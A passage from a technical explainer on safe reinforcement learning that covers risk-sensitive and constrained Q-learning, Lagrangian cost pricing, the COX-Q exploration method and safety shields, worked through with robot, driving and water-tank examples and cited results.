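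These rules cannot replace the penalty if the harm is not reflected in the reward. García and Fernández discuss a grid devised by Geibel and Wysotzki where 21% of moves go in the wrong direction. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, while entering an error state ends the episode with a reward of 0. Every policy has the same worst outcome, and going straight to an error state produces no more variation in reward than going straight to a goal. Neither worst-case learning nor a penalty on variance would therefore make the agent avoid the error states.

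### Recent risk-sensitive Q-learning

Risk-sensitive methods are meant to change what the learner prefers, which better estimates alone cannot do. *Value Flows* (2025) tests this on a chain of states with highly variable rewards at the end. The training data is 100,000 transitions collected by a random policy, and the aim is to maximise the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. Ordinary Q-learning quickly found the policy with the best expected return but never learned the cautious one. The study compares it with distributional methods, which learn the whole range of possible returns instead of only their average.

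Results on actual violations are less convincing. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, trained a distributional Q-learner to steer a simulated robot to a series of goals past ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. They added a term based on the CVaR of the recorded violation costs to the training loss. Over 100 test episodes:

| Learner | Goals reached | Average violation cost |
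|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 239 | 0.05 |
| Term based on average cost | 329 | 0.06 |
| Term based on CVaR | 448 | 0.05 |

The CVaR version reached nearly twice as many goals, but its average violation cost stayed the same. It is unclear how the CVaR term influences the choice of action, since it is computed from recorded costs and not from the network's estimates. Two risk levels gave identical results. Training began with ε = 1.0, so the robot's first actions were entirely random.

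Estimating the worst outcomes is hard because few samples fall among them. A CVaR learner also has to track the threshold that marks off the worst share of outcomes, which moves whenever the Q-values change. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, point out that when the share is 20%, an error of 1 in the threshold can cause an error of 4 in the target. To limit this, they adjust the step sizes and the choice of samples during training. In 20 runs on a Bitcoin trading task with 856,000 samples, this cut the average mismatch between the Q-values and their targets by about 85%, from 1.22 to 0.19. The trained policy earned 23.6% on later data, less than the 35.4% from holding Bitcoin, but with a fifth of the volatility.

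Part of this improvement depends on a sampling rule that would be dangerous on a robot. For the first 60% of training, the learner picks the action it has tried least often in the current state. A bad choice does no damage in this trading study, but the same rule would make a robot beside a staircase swerve as often as it moves forward.

The theory also suggests that long tasks are difficult. *Reinforcement Learning With Markov Risk Measures And Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczynski and Zhang, 2026) proves a bound on the total shortfall of a risk-averse Q-learner that grows as H² · N^H · √K, where H is the number of steps per episode, N the number of samples in a small batch and K the number of episodes. With N = 2, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the bound by about 4,000, though actual learners may do much better.

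### Random exploration remains

The main objection to all these methods is that a cautious target does not change how epsilon-greedy exploration chooses its random actions. With ε = 0.1, the delivery robot swerves on one in thirty visits to the landing, whatever target it uses. A cautious target can make those visits less frequent, but each one remains just as dangerous. García and Fernández observe that most methods of this kind aim for a safe final policy and pay little attention to safety during learning. Convergence requirements make the problem worse because they include trying every action repeatedly. *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019), which applies Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule to trading, notes that the rule converges under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning.

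The usual response is to make exploration depend on the risk. Boltzmann exploration, for example, chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where the temperature T sets how random the choice is. On the landing with T = 5, the robot makes the harmless choice to turn back on about 35% of visits, far more often than an epsilon-greedy learner does, and makes the dangerous choice to swerve on only about six in a million. Edith Law's 2005 method replaces the Q-value in this formula with a weighted sum of the Q-value and a safety score, which is lower for actions with unpredictable results.

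Gehring and Precup proposed a different measure in 2013, also called controllability. Their learner keeps a second number for each action, C(s, a), which settles at minus the average size of the action's surprises. It then chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w · C(s, a). Suppose one action has a Q-value of 6 and an average surprise of 4, while another has a Q-value of 5 and an average surprise of 0.5. With w = 0.5, their scores are 4 and 4.75, so the learner takes the second, steadier action. The method worked on a simulated helicopter that had to hover.

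This reply only partly succeeds, because the learner must first discover which actions are risky. While all three Q-values on the landing are still 0, Boltzmann exploration makes the robot swerve on one visit in three. García and Fernández identify this as the main drawback of risk-directed exploration. A designer who already knows that swerving is dangerous can set its Q-value in the table to −50 before training, which makes even the first visit as safe as later ones. This is less reliable with a neural network.

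### When these methods are enough

A penalty or a cautious target is enough when violations during training are acceptable and only the finished policy needs to be safe. This is usually the case in a simulator, and may be on a real machine if the worst accident is a scratch and someone is there to reset it. The designer also needs at least a rough idea of the probability of harm, and a safer route has to exist. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that many real tasks have no sufficiently accurate simulator. For those tasks, these methods can supplement other safeguards but should not be the only one.

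If violations keep accumulating at a steady rate after the Q-values have settled, and nearly all of them follow exploratory steps, making the target more cautious is unlikely to stop them. If they come from greedy steps and the Q-values are accurate, the penalty may be too small, and doubling it in a simulator is a quick way to check. When the penalty is too large, violations and progress on the task both nearly disappear, and the learner spends long periods far from both the hazard and the goal.

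With a pessimistic target, realised returns should be somewhat higher than predicted. On the landing, Gaskett's rule with β = 0.1 predicts a return of 0.98, while an epsilon-greedy learner can expect about 4.4. A much wider gap suggests that the learner is rejecting routes it could safely use.

The penalised return is a poor warning signal. With a penalty of 30, a robot on the short route averages 7 points per trip and one on the safe route averages 6, so the learning curve looks better for the robot that has a disaster in one trip out of ten.

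## Keeping a separate account of cost

Constrained Q-learning keeps reward and harm separate instead of combining them in a penalised return. It learns two Q-functions, Q_r for future reward and Q_c for future cost, and the designer sets a cost limit rather than a penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses between two routes on each trip. Route A goes through a crowded hall, gives a reward of 10 and causes 0.2 bumps on average. Route B is empty and gives a reward of 6 with no bumps. The limit is an average of 0.1 bumps per trip. Always taking A breaks the limit, but the robot can stay within it and earn more than 6 by taking A on some trips. The best policy takes each route half the time, for an average reward of 8 and 0.1 bumps per trip.

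### Putting a price on cost

One way to combine the two Q-functions is to choose the action with the highest value of Q_r − λ · Q_c. Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm adjusts it during training:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (C − d) )

where C is the average cost of the current policy, d is the limit and η is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it. With a fixed λ, this would simply be the penalty method again.

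Route A is worth 10 − 0.2 × λ and route B is worth 6, so the robot switches from A to B when λ passes 20. With η = 10, each trip by A raises λ by 1 and each trip by B lowers it by 1. If λ starts at 0, the robot takes A on its first 20 trips and causes about four bumps where the limit allows two. After that it switches back and forth between the routes. Its long-run averages are correct, but none of the policies it follows is the best one. Fixing λ at 20 doesn't solve the problem, because the two routes are then worth the same and always taking A looks as good as mixing. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that a fixed multiplier is generally not equivalent to the constrained problem.

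Both Q-functions have to use the same next action in their targets:

a* = the action b with the highest Q_r(s′, b) − λ · Q_c(s′, b)

reward target = r + γ · Q_r(s′, a*)

cost target = c + γ · Q_c(s′, a*)

If each Q-function used its own best action instead, the state before the choice of route would appear to offer A's reward of 10 with B's cost of 0, though no route offers both. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, consider it critical to update both functions with the action taken, as Sarsa does.

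The multiplier also has to change slowly. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for safe driving, sets the multiplier's step size far below the policy's so that the policy has time to respond. But slow adjustment prolongs the first breach of the limit. With η = 1 instead of 10, the robot takes A on its first 200 trips and causes about 20 more bumps than the limit allows. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) reports the same pattern in its comparison methods, which start with a weight of zero on cost and exceed the budget at first. Starting with a high λ helps only if the learner already has some estimate of costs, because λ · Q_c is 0 for any λ while every entry in Q_c is 0.

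### When the best policy has to be random

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a greedy optimal policy. A constrained one may not, as the two routes show, but its optimal policy usually needs little randomness. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (Zhou, Wei and Ying, 2023) uses a result from the 1980s that, with N constraints, some optimal policy chooses randomly in at most N combinations of state and time step. With one limit on bumps, the robot therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, at one step of the episode.

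Half of the robot's trips then use a route that would exceed the limit if the robot always took it. A designer who wants the expected number of bumps to stay below 0.1 on every trip should choose B and accept the lower reward.

A greedy learner can't represent the mixture, but a learner with a bonus for randomness can. For the two routes, such a bonus with strength T gives

probability of A = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(4 − 0.2 × λ) / T ) )

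With T = 1, the robot takes A on 55% of trips at λ = 19, on 50% at λ = 20 and on 45% at λ = 21. A small change in λ now produces a small change in behaviour, so λ can settle at 20. But the robot also randomises where it shouldn't. Between two harmless actions worth 6 and 4, it picks the worse one about 12% of the time.

SAC suits this approach partly because it already has such a bonus. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual combination, SAC-Lagrangian, in which the actor learns to minimise −Q_r + λ · Q_c.

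### Removing costly actions before taking the maximum

The second way to combine the Q-functions doesn't need a price. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, take the maximum only over actions that meet the constraints:

target = r + γ · max_{b in S(s′)} Q_r(s′, b)

where S(s′) is the set of actions in s′ whose estimated cost is within the limit. On the two routes, only B passes. The robot loses 2 points of reward compared with the best mixture, but it doesn't flip between routes and every trip meets the limit.

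The filter has to apply in the target as well as in the choice of action. In an example by Kalweit and colleagues, one branch leads to a forbidden path worth 3 and a permitted path worth 1, while another branch leads to a permitted path worth 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the first branch at 3. If the filter acts only when the learner chooses an action, the learner enters that branch, can't take the forbidden path, and receives 1. If the filter also applies in the target, the first branch is valued at 1 and the learner correctly chooses the other. As with the whisky drinking in the gridworld, the error occurs because the target is computed from an action that the learner won't execute.

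Some constraints depend on what the learner does over several steps. Kalweit and colleagues estimate these costs over a fixed number of steps, H, without discounting. One estimate, J_1, covers the cost of the next step. The others build on it:

J_h(s, a) ← (1 − α) · J_h(s, a) + α · ( j + J_{h−1}(s′, a*) )

where j is the cost just incurred and a* is the permitted action with the highest Q_r. With steps of two seconds and H = 5, the designer can directly require at most two lane changes in ten seconds. A discounted cost would make such a limit harder to state.

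In tests on small decision trees, constrained Q-learning needed 25% fewer samples than Q-learning with an extreme penalty when there was one distracting branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten. The larger test was a motorway simulation in which the car had to drive near a desired speed, keep right and limit its lane changes. Constrained Q-learning was the only method that satisfied all the rules at every step, averaged over ten training runs. The learner that filtered actions only when choosing them never changed lanes. Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 settings for each of two penalty methods, but the resulting cars either drove too slowly or broke many rules.

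This is good evidence for putting the filter in the target, but it is less informative about avoiding collisions while learning. A planner with a model of other drivers supplied the collision checks, and the compared methods used them too. The learned cost estimate covered only the number of lane changes. All the methods trained on the same 500,000 transitions, which a random policy had already collected in the simulator. Kalweit and colleagues also trained the method on about 20,000 transitions from recordings of German motorways. In simulation, the resulting policy did as well as the simulator-trained one with 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, but a gap opened with 50 or more.

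Without such a planner, the filter depends on learned estimates that are initially wrong. *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (2020) also filters actions in the target, but its safety guarantee starts only after the first update. During the first episode, the learner acts essentially at random, and the method records violations of a stricter, artificial boundary to try to learn about danger before the learner crosses the real one.

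The filter can also rule out every action. Suppose the robot ends up in a dense crowd on 1% of trips, and every action there causes at least five bumps. Five bumps on 1% of trips add only 0.05 to the average, which is within the limit of 0.1, but no action in the crowd passes the filter. The designer must therefore supply a fallback action. Kalweit and colleagues chose to keep driving in the same lane, which they treated as always safe.

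### What the proofs guarantee

Triple-Q, proposed by Wei and colleagues, comes closest to a constrained version of Q-learning with a proof. *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) had earlier combined Q-learning with Lagrange multipliers, but its bound allowed violations to keep growing. Triple-Q has two Q-functions and a "virtual queue", a running total of how far the learner has exceeded the limit. The learner divides its K training episodes into blocks of K^0.6 and updates the queue after each block, aiming for a slightly stricter limit than the real one. The queue divided by K^0.2 serves as λ. With a million episodes, each block has about 4,000, and λ stays the same within a block.

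Wei and colleagues proved that Triple-Q's regret, its total shortfall in reward compared with the best permitted policy, grows roughly as K^0.8, and that its total violation is zero if K is large enough. For the two routes, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, the formula in the theorem requires K to be more than 10^42 trips. Constants in such proofs are usually very loose, so this number is a poor guide to how the algorithm performs in practice, but a designer can't rely on the guarantee for a real training run.

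More importantly, a method can achieve "zero violation" even if some episodes break the limit, because the total counts an episode below the limit as negative, which can cancel an episode above it. If the robot makes 1,000 trips by A and then 1,000 by B, its total violation is zero, although in the first 1,000 trips it caused about 100 more bumps than the limit allowed. This may be acceptable if the cost is a minor nuisance, but if the cost is harm to a person, later caution does not undo it.

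Triple-Q also doesn't produce a single good policy. As Zhou and colleagues explain, the designer would have to store every policy from training and draw one at random for each episode. Their method, PRI, first uses short runs of Triple-Q to find where a random choice is necessary, then learns the probabilities there and outputs a single policy. Its regret grows as √K in problems whose good and bad actions are sufficiently distinct. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, that is 1,000, compared with about 63,000 for Triple-Q. PRI's violation count still lets episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare offset episodes that violate it.

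*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) introduced the distinction between totals that allow cancellation and those that don't. The stricter count, often called strong violation, adds only the excesses, so the robot's 1,000 trips by A count in full. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues proved the first bound on strong violation for a Lagrangian method, but the algorithm required a lot of computation.

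In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) then showed that cancellation is a practical problem. They used a random task with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made the reward conflict with the constraint. An ordinary multiplier method kept breaking the limit as training continued. Changing its learning rate changed the speed of the oscillations but did not make them smaller. Adding a bonus for randomness and a pull on the multiplier towards zero damped them, and the policy settled.

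The strong violation of this regularised method grows at most as K^0.93. The share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount therefore shrinks to zero, but very slowly. If the constant in the bound were 1, the method could exceed the limit by 0.1 in every episode for about 10^14 episodes without breaking the bound. The method did considerably better in simulations.

| Source | Learns a model of the environment | Bound on total violation over K episodes | Can safe episodes cancel unsafe ones? |
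|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | No | Zero for very large K | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | Zero in sufficiently distinct problems | Yes |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Grows as K^0.93 | No |

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, reduced the total strong violation to a nearly constant level. Their algorithm starts with a target well below the limit and moves it closer as its estimates improve. It learns a model and works only with tables. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) extends the stricter count to larger problems with a linear structure. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) counts violations so that a step below the limit can't offset one above it, even within the same episode.

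For deployment, the final policy matters more than the average over training. Tran and colleagues proved that a regularised, model-free learner can end with a single policy that is nearly optimal and nearly meets the limit. Their analysis covers off-policy data and, with suitable structure, very large state spaces. In the tabular case, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 64, compared with about 16,000 in the earlier analysis.

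These results still require prior knowledge. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) gives the learner a safe policy to start with. The learner runs this policy until it has enough data to confirm that similar policies are safe too, and only then starts to improve the reward.

### Within the limit when tested, over it while learning

An off-policy learner limits the cost of its target policy, but its behaviour policy may incur a higher cost because it adds exploration. Suppose a walking robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step above 2.34 metres per second, and the limit is 5 per episode of 1,000 steps. Under the target policy, the robot walks at a steady 2.2 metres per second and incurs no cost. If exploration makes its speed vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, it exceeds the threshold on about 8% of steps. A test without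 exploration would show zero cost, even though the robot incurs a cost of about 80 per episode during data collection.

The multiplier corrects this only if the cost in its update includes the cost of exploration. If the algorithm uses the target policy's cost of zero, λ falls and the robot speeds up. If it uses the cost incurred during data collection, λ rises until the robot slows to about 2.08, where the same exploration has a cost of about 5. Some exploration is too dangerous for any value of λ to correct. For example, if the delivery robot swerves at random on one visit in thirty to the landing, it breaks a limit of one in a hundred however high λ becomes.

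SAC's cost estimates already include its ordinary exploration noise, but the gap between estimated and actual cost reappears when the designer adds extra exploration to speed up learning. The tendency to underestimate costs makes this worse by keeping the penalty weight too low.

### From worst-case costs to controlled exploration

Researchers first tried to make SAC's cost estimates more cautious. WCSAC (worst-case SAC), which Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the average cost with its conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. According to *GIN* (2022), a study of automated driving that uses the method, WCSAC learns the mean and variance of future cost and assumes that this cost follows a bell curve. If the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 4, the average of the worst 10% is about 12. A policy with these costs would meet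 a limit of 10 on average but fail the stricter test.

CAL, from Wu and colleagues, raises the cost estimates when several critics disagree and makes the multiplier respond faster. Its actor behaves as if the price were

max( 0, λ + k · (Q_c − d) )

With λ = 1 and k = 10, the weight on cost is 1 at the limit, 6 when the estimate is 0.5 above it, and 0 when the estimate is 0.1 below. This pushes the policy back strongly as soon as it exceeds the limit, even before λ rises. In tests on navigation and speed-limit tasks, CAL matched the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training.

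ORAC, from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds active exploration by trying actions that might give more reward or less cost than the current estimates suggest. In a maze task with two settings, ORAC succeeded in 100% and 80% of runs, compared with 60% and 30% for WCSAC and none for SAC-Lagrangian. But Li and colleagues point out that ORAC does not enforce the cost limit while collecting data. Their COX-Q algorithm, from March 2026, is an attempt to do so.

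### How COX-Q works

COX-Q builds on SAC, whose actor outputs an average action and some random variation around it. During data collection, COX-Q shifts the average action to explore. It sets the direction of the shift first, then its length.

If the expected future cost is within the limit, the shift follows the direction in which an optimistic estimate of reward rises fastest. Above the limit, COX-Q subtracts λ times the cost direction from the reward direction and checks that the result neither lowers reward nor raises cost. Suppose one unit of acceleration raises a car's reward estimate by 3 and its cost estimate by 1, while one unit of steering raises the reward estimate by 1 and leaves the cost unchanged. With λ = 1 and equal random variation in both, the combined direction is 2 units of acceleration for each unit of steering. Because this would raise the cost, COX-Q removes the acceleration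 and explores only by steering.

The length of the shift depends on how much of the limit remains. If a shift would raise the expected cost, its length is at most

(limit − current expected cost) / (rise in expected cost per unit of shift)

If the limit is 1, the expected cost is 0.8 and each unit of shift raises that cost by 0.5, the longest permitted shift is 0.4 units. If the expected cost is already over the limit, COX-Q makes no shift that would raise it further. A separate rule compares the average cost of recent experience with the limit and reduces the maximum shift when that average is too high.

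These calculations depend on the cost estimates, so COX-Q also changes how it learns them. It uses truncated quantile critics, networks that each predict a range of possible totals instead of one average. In the speed-limit tasks, five critics produce 25 values each. COX-Q pools and sorts them, then discards some of the highest reward values and some of the lowest cost values to counteract the usual tendency to overestimate reward and underestimate cost. For example, if ten cost values are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, their average is 2, and discarding the two zeros raises it to 2.5. COX-Q also uses disagreement between the critics, which indicates where the estimates are uncertain, to guide exploration.

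The limit needs converting too, because the critics estimate discounted costs. Li and colleagues multiply the per-episode limit by (1 − γ^T) / (T · (1 − γ)), where T is the number of steps. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, a limit of 5 becomes about 0.5. The conversion assumes costs are spread evenly over the episode.

### What the tests found

Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with four on-policy methods and with CAL, ORAC, a newer version of WCSAC, and a cautious form of SAC-Lagrangian. They ran each method ten times on four speed-limit tasks and five navigation tasks.

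In the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q had almost no cost when tested, and its training cost stayed close to or below the limit, especially in the middle and later stages. Each competing off-policy method exceeded the limit during training on at least one task. The paper gives the cost limit as 5 per episode in its main text but 25 in its appendix, so anyone repeating the comparison should check which value the code uses.

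The results were less favourable on the navigation tasks. Training and test costs eventually fell below the limit of 10, but both exceeded it early on, when the critics underestimated costs. Replacing the new exploration rule with ORAC's, or removing it, made little difference. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, so the rule rarely had anything to correct. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated costs, rather than the exploration method, are the main obstacle when violations are rare.

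The third set of tests used simulated driving, with an overtaking task, an intersection and a T-junction. These totals cover all three:

| Method | Collisions and road departures during data collection | Unsafe episodes in 6,000 tests | Tests that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 14,179 | 933 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5,290 | 330 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC, with the new critics | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
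| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q had the fewest unsafe test episodes, and ORAC came close only because it failed to finish many of its trips. But CAL had fewer accidents during data collection, so a designer who trains on real vehicles might reasonably prefer it. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so modest differences may be due to chance.

None of the methods met the cost limit for driving. Each unsafe event added 10 to the cost, and the limit was 0.01 per episode, which allows one event in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had about 23 events per 1,000 episodes. Li and colleagues had set the limit close to zero to keep the learner in the region where exploration must be restricted.

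Li and colleagues also caution that COX-Q does not effectively control the cost of data collection while its critics are unreliable, particularly early in training. The accident counts leave out the first 5,120 steps of each run, before the learner had any useful estimates. On a real machine, those steps may be the most dangerous. They suggest adding a model of the environment or a separate analysis of the states from which the learner can still avoid danger.

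### Signs of trouble in the log

Either kind of constrained Q-learning requires a reliable cost signal and a limit that some policy can meet, preferably by some margin. The log should have separate entries for λ, the estimated cost, and the actual cost incurred during data collection and during testing.

If λ and the actual cost keep rising and falling together, the learner is probably switching between policies that meet the limit and policies that exceed it. A smaller step size for λ may only lengthen the unsafe periods, so the designer should first try a stronger bonus for randomness. If λ falls towards zero while tests exceed the limit, the cost estimates are too low. If tests meet the limit but data collection doesn't, the extra cost comes from exploration.

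A multiplier that never stops rising is a sign that the learner can't meet the limit. When rewards are never negative, the correct λ is at most the largest possible total reward divided by the margin by which some policy meets the limit. Route B meets the limit with a margin of 0.1, so λ shouldn't need to exceed 10 / 0.1 = 100. If it keeps climbing past 100, the designer should check the cost signal and the exploration rate before training further. With a filter, the sign is a growing share of steps on which no action passes and the fallback takes over.

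## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

Constrained Q-learning can keep an average cost within a limit, but an epsilon-greedy learner may still take a dangerous action at random. A shield checks every action, including random ones, before the learner executes it, and removes or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. A robot with a correct shield never swerves on the landing beside the stairs, even on its first visit, when all its Q-values are still zero. But the designer has to supply a model of how the robot's surroundings can behave.

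### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield in five steps:

1. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic. Software translates it into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records whatever part of the past matters to the rule.
2. The designer describes the environment with a second automaton. It lists everything that could follow each action, but gives no probabilities.
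3. The software combines the two into a game. The system chooses actions, the environment chooses any outcome the model permits, and the system loses if it ever breaks the rule.
4. Working backwards from the violations, the software marks every state from which the environment could force one. The remaining states form the winning region.
5. In each winning state, the shield allows the actions that keep the system inside the winning region whatever the environment does.

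Every winning state has at least one such action, so the shield never leaves the learner without a choice.

The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The level must stay between 1 and 99 litres, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner has to save heating energy without being told how energy use depends on the water level.

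Suppose the level is 98 and the valve has to stay open for one more second. Up to 2 litres may flow in with nothing flowing out, so the tank may reach 100, and this state counts as lost. A level of 96 with two seconds to go is also lost, because it can lead to 98 with one second to go. Opening the valve at 94 can lead to that state, so the shield blocks it. The shield allows opening only at 93 or below, where the level can reach at most 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. By the same reasoning, the valve may close only at 4 litres or more, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3 litres. The complete game has 602 states, and the software computed the shield in less than a second.

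Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield interferes as little as the model allows. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force the learner to break the rule, whatever it did next. A coarse model can still make the shield too strict. If the real inflow never exceeds 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 would be safe, but the shield blocks it.

### Listing allowed actions or replacing the chosen one

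A pre-shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses. Q-learning then takes the highest-valued action on the list and draws its exploratory actions from the same list. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. Suppose a cart blocks the way across the landing. A pre-shield would allow the robot only to turn back. With a post-shield, the robot might choose to roll onward, but the shield would make it turn back.

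A post-shield works with any learning algorithm and with an already trained policy, but the action it substitutes may be a poor one for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner submit a ranking of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. A Q-table already contains such a ranking, so with Q-learning both designs can execute the same greedy action. They then differ mainly in what the learner stores after a replacement.

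Q-learning's convergence guarantee still holds for the actions the shield permits if the shield does not change over time and a post-shield chooses replacement actions with fixed probabilities. The learner's state must also include anything in the shield's state that affects which actions the shield allows. In the tank example, the learner has to observe both the water level and how long the valve has kept its present setting.

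### The first experiments

The 2017 tests covered four tasks. In the driving task, a deep Q-network steered a car around a block. With a shield, the car never hit a wall and the network learned faster. Without one, the car was still crashing when training ended. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early with no rescued divers. The learner followed both rules, and its score stayed about the same.

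On a 9-by-9 grid, a Q-learner had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shielded learner kept these rules and reached the maximum reward, whereas an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions did not. In the water tank experiment, Q-learning and Sarsa found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

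The method worked in these tests, but the conditions were favourable. The grid models were exact, and in Seaquest the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator. Learning on the grid was probably faster partly because the learner could update several Q-values at once when the shield replaced an action.

### Allowing a small risk

A shield of this kind treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one, so it may block nearly every action for a drone in gusty wind. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed using a model with probabilities and tolerating a limited risk in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). The published version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), reports tests on the arcade game PAC-MAN and on service robots, where shielded learners needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes.

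Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give the threshold rule in its simplest form:

risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1)

allow a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and h is the lookahead, the number of steps over which the shield measures risk. The term m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′ over the remaining h − 1 steps. It equals 1 if s′ is unsafe.

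Suppose the landing is wet. Rolling onward has a 2% risk of a fall, turning back 0.5% and swerving 100%. With δ = 1%, the shield allows only turning back. It also lets the robot enter the landing, because the robot can then turn back, which keeps the risk of entering at 0.5%. If the landing freezes and the risks of rolling onward and turning back rise to 6% and 3%, every action exceeds δ. The shield then falls back on the safest action, turning back.

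The original rule of Jansen and colleagues instead compares each action's risk with that of the safest action. It may, for example, allow actions with up to twice the lowest risk. At least one action always passes, but if the safest action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) shows how the threshold affects a simulated delivery drone. In each cell of a grid, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. With a threshold of zero, the drone took a long way around a building. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward than with a zero threshold or no shield. The learner was a version of PPO that accepts a list of allowed actions, so the result is better evidence about the choice of threshold than about any particular form of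 Q-learning.

### Why the total risk can exceed the limit

The threshold rule calculates the risk from the current state onward and leaves out any risk the learner has already taken. Suppose a robot has to cross three rooms with a total crash risk of at most 20%. In each of the first two rooms, it can take a safe path or a shortcut with a 10% risk. The third room has an unavoidable risk of 10%.

In the first room, the shield calculates the shortcut's crash risk as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. The result is 19% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), so the shield allows the shortcut. In the second room, the same calculation gives 19% again, and the shield allows the second shortcut too. A robot that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability 27.1% (1 − 0.9³). These numbers come from an example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026).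 In a long task the excess can be much larger, because the permitted risks add up.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defends this kind of shield by arguing that a stricter one would block actions because of risks the learner has already survived. That is reasonable if the limit covers only the risk from the current moment onward. But it breaks a promise of at most a 20% chance of a crash per trip, because risks survived earlier in the trip count toward that limit.

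Adding a memory to the shield helps, but Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can guarantee the limit and also permit every policy that meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into a left or a right room, each with one safe action and one that causes a certain crash, and the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. A policy that crashes in only one of the rooms meets the limit. But a shield that permits both such policies must also permit one that crashes in whichever room the robot enters, because the shield observes only that room and not what the policy would have done in the other.

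The designer must therefore give up some safe policies. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and gradually add permissions for specific sequences of states and actions. Before each addition, the software checks that even the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit meets the limit. Their online version collects the sequences during operation but adds permissions only between episodes, because adding them during an episode can let an unsafe policy through.

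They tested the shields on a power-management task, in which a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The policy was greedy and took no account of safety, and the limit was 1%:

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% |
| Threshold relative to the safest action | 47.9% | about 100% |
| Online version with memory | 1.0% | 79.0% |
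| Safest actions only | 0% | 77.1% |

The threshold shield had no effect. The shield with a memory met the limit but allowed barely more actions than the strictest shield. Its advantage was clearer in a slippery corridor with a 10% limit, where it allowed about 20% of the greedy policy's actions, while the other two shields allowed 2%.

Another solution is to add information to the learner's state, much as tracking the remaining cost budget can turn a limit on total cost into a constraint on each step. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) combine an enlarged state with a shield and prove that the learner stays within its probability limit during both training and testing. Their method, like that of Heck and colleagues, requires a model with known probabilities.

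### Learning the probabilities during training

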